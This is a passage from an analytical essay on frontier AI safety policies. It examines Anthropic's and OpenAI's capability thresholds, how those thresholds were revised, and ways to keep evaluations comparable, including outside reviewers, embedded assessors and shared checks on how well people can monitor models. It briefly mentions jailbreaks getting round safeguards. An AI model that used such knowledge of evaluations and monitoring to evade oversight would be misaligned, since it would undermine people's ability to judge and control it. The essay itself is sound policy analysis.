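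Anthropic allows a similar argument but sets conditions on its use. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, how that affected its decision, and what benefits it expects. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. When the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that oversees the company's public mission, must approve it as well as the chief executive.

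Anthropic has also made promises that depend on what its rivals do. They cover "highly capable" models, those that cross its AI research threshold. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, and delay if necessary.

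Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. In that case, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It is open about this, but its firmest commitments therefore apply where it would lose least by keeping them.

### Are the developers moving the goalposts?

Critics can make a serious case that commercial pressure influenced these revisions. The companies write the thresholds, run the tests, decide the results and sell the models. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 protections to a model. In its October 2024 review, the company found that it had completed a set of evaluations three days late, and its new policy lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic itself gave competition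 as one reason for version 3.0 of the policy.

The institutions behind the thresholds may also change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Because these accounts conflict, the report is weak evidence of declining commitment.

Many of the individual revisions have good explanations. Anthropic said that testing every three months had forced its teams to repeat evaluations instead of improving them, and being three days late harmed nobody. It justified the security change by arguing that the CBRN danger comes from large numbers of people getting round the safeguards, which a widely shared jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft by an employee. This is plausible, but it has the same gap as Google DeepMind's reasoning about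 theft, because a single thief could publish the weights.

The first thresholds were guesses. In 2023, nobody had run a large uplift trial or seen a model break into a well-protected system, and both OpenAI and Anthropic said they expected to revise their thresholds. If the companies had kept those guesses, Anthropic would still be applying ASL-3 safeguards because of a level of self-replication that it no longer considers dangerous enough to need them. OpenAI might have kept concentrating on release even after an incident showed that testing can be dangerous too.

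A change to a threshold is, by itself, poor evidence of bad faith. Its timing and direction are better evidence. A revision deserves the most suspicion when it raises a threshold that a current model is about to cross and the company does not say how that model would have done under the old wording. Anthropic's replacement of the entry-level research threshold meets the first condition and partly meets the second, since Anthropic published a verdict on Opus 4.6 but stopped applying the old test to later models.

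The complaint that moving thresholds prevent comparison over time is stronger, because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Suppose a company reports in 2025 that a model is below its AI research threshold, and reports the same about a much stronger model in 2026. If the company raised the threshold in between, readers can learn almost nothing from the two reports about whether the danger grew. Yet they will naturally conclude that it stayed below a fixed threshold.

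### Ways to keep the record comparable

The simplest remedy for a moving baseline is to use two baselines. A fixed one, such as a stored model from 2023, would show the total change since then, and a current one would show what the newest model adds. In the example of the seven releases, the total would be a 3.6-fold increase and the newest model's gain would be one-fifth. Policymakers need both figures, because the total indicates how much to spend on defences such as vaccines and DNA screening, and the gain indicates how much a developer could achieve by holding one model back.

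Anthropic already publishes dated versions of its wording, most with the edits marked, and a log of the reasons for the changes. But few readers can work out from the edits whether a particular model would have crossed the old threshold. A developer could solve this by judging its current models under both the old and the new wording whenever it makes a change. This would take little extra work, since the evidence is the same, and would immediately show whether any model crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

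Fixing the criteria before testing is more controversial. The Amazon and Active Site researchers did so for their trials. Anthropic abandoned the idea for its policy because its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve them in advance. A developer could still fix its criteria for each model by recording its tests and pass marks shortly before the evaluation, giving the record to an outsider, and publishing it with the results.

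Outside review has progressed furthest in practice. Under Anthropic's rules, reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, receive reports with almost nothing removed, and may publish their disagreements. But a review is compulsory only if the trustees ask for one, or if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public report. Raising the threshold therefore also postpones the compulsory review. Anthropic has let METR examine its work before a review was compulsory, though a company can withdraw voluntary access. Anthropic also plans to have a third party check each year whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

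In November 2026, OpenAI began letting outside researchers work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and describes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors will examine how well OpenAI's models behave and how well its safeguards and monitoring work, which should help to show whether the company does what it promises. OpenAI's list of subjects for the assessors does not include where to set the thresholds.

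None of these measures would make one company's thresholds comparable with another's. OpenAI has called for shared standards among developers, and for internationally compatible methods of measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow down or stop. Common rules would also weaken the argument for relaxing safeguards when a rival does, because the rival would have accepted the same obligations.

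*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a more specific proposal, which OpenAI's leaders later made in a post. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. Developers would judge when a model has reached a limit by measuring how well it predicts text and combining that measure with other tests.

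The proposal leaves open the first threshold and the standard for passing it. Its limits would also rise as people's own abilities grow. If those abilities include what people can do with AI tools, each new model would raise the limit for the next.
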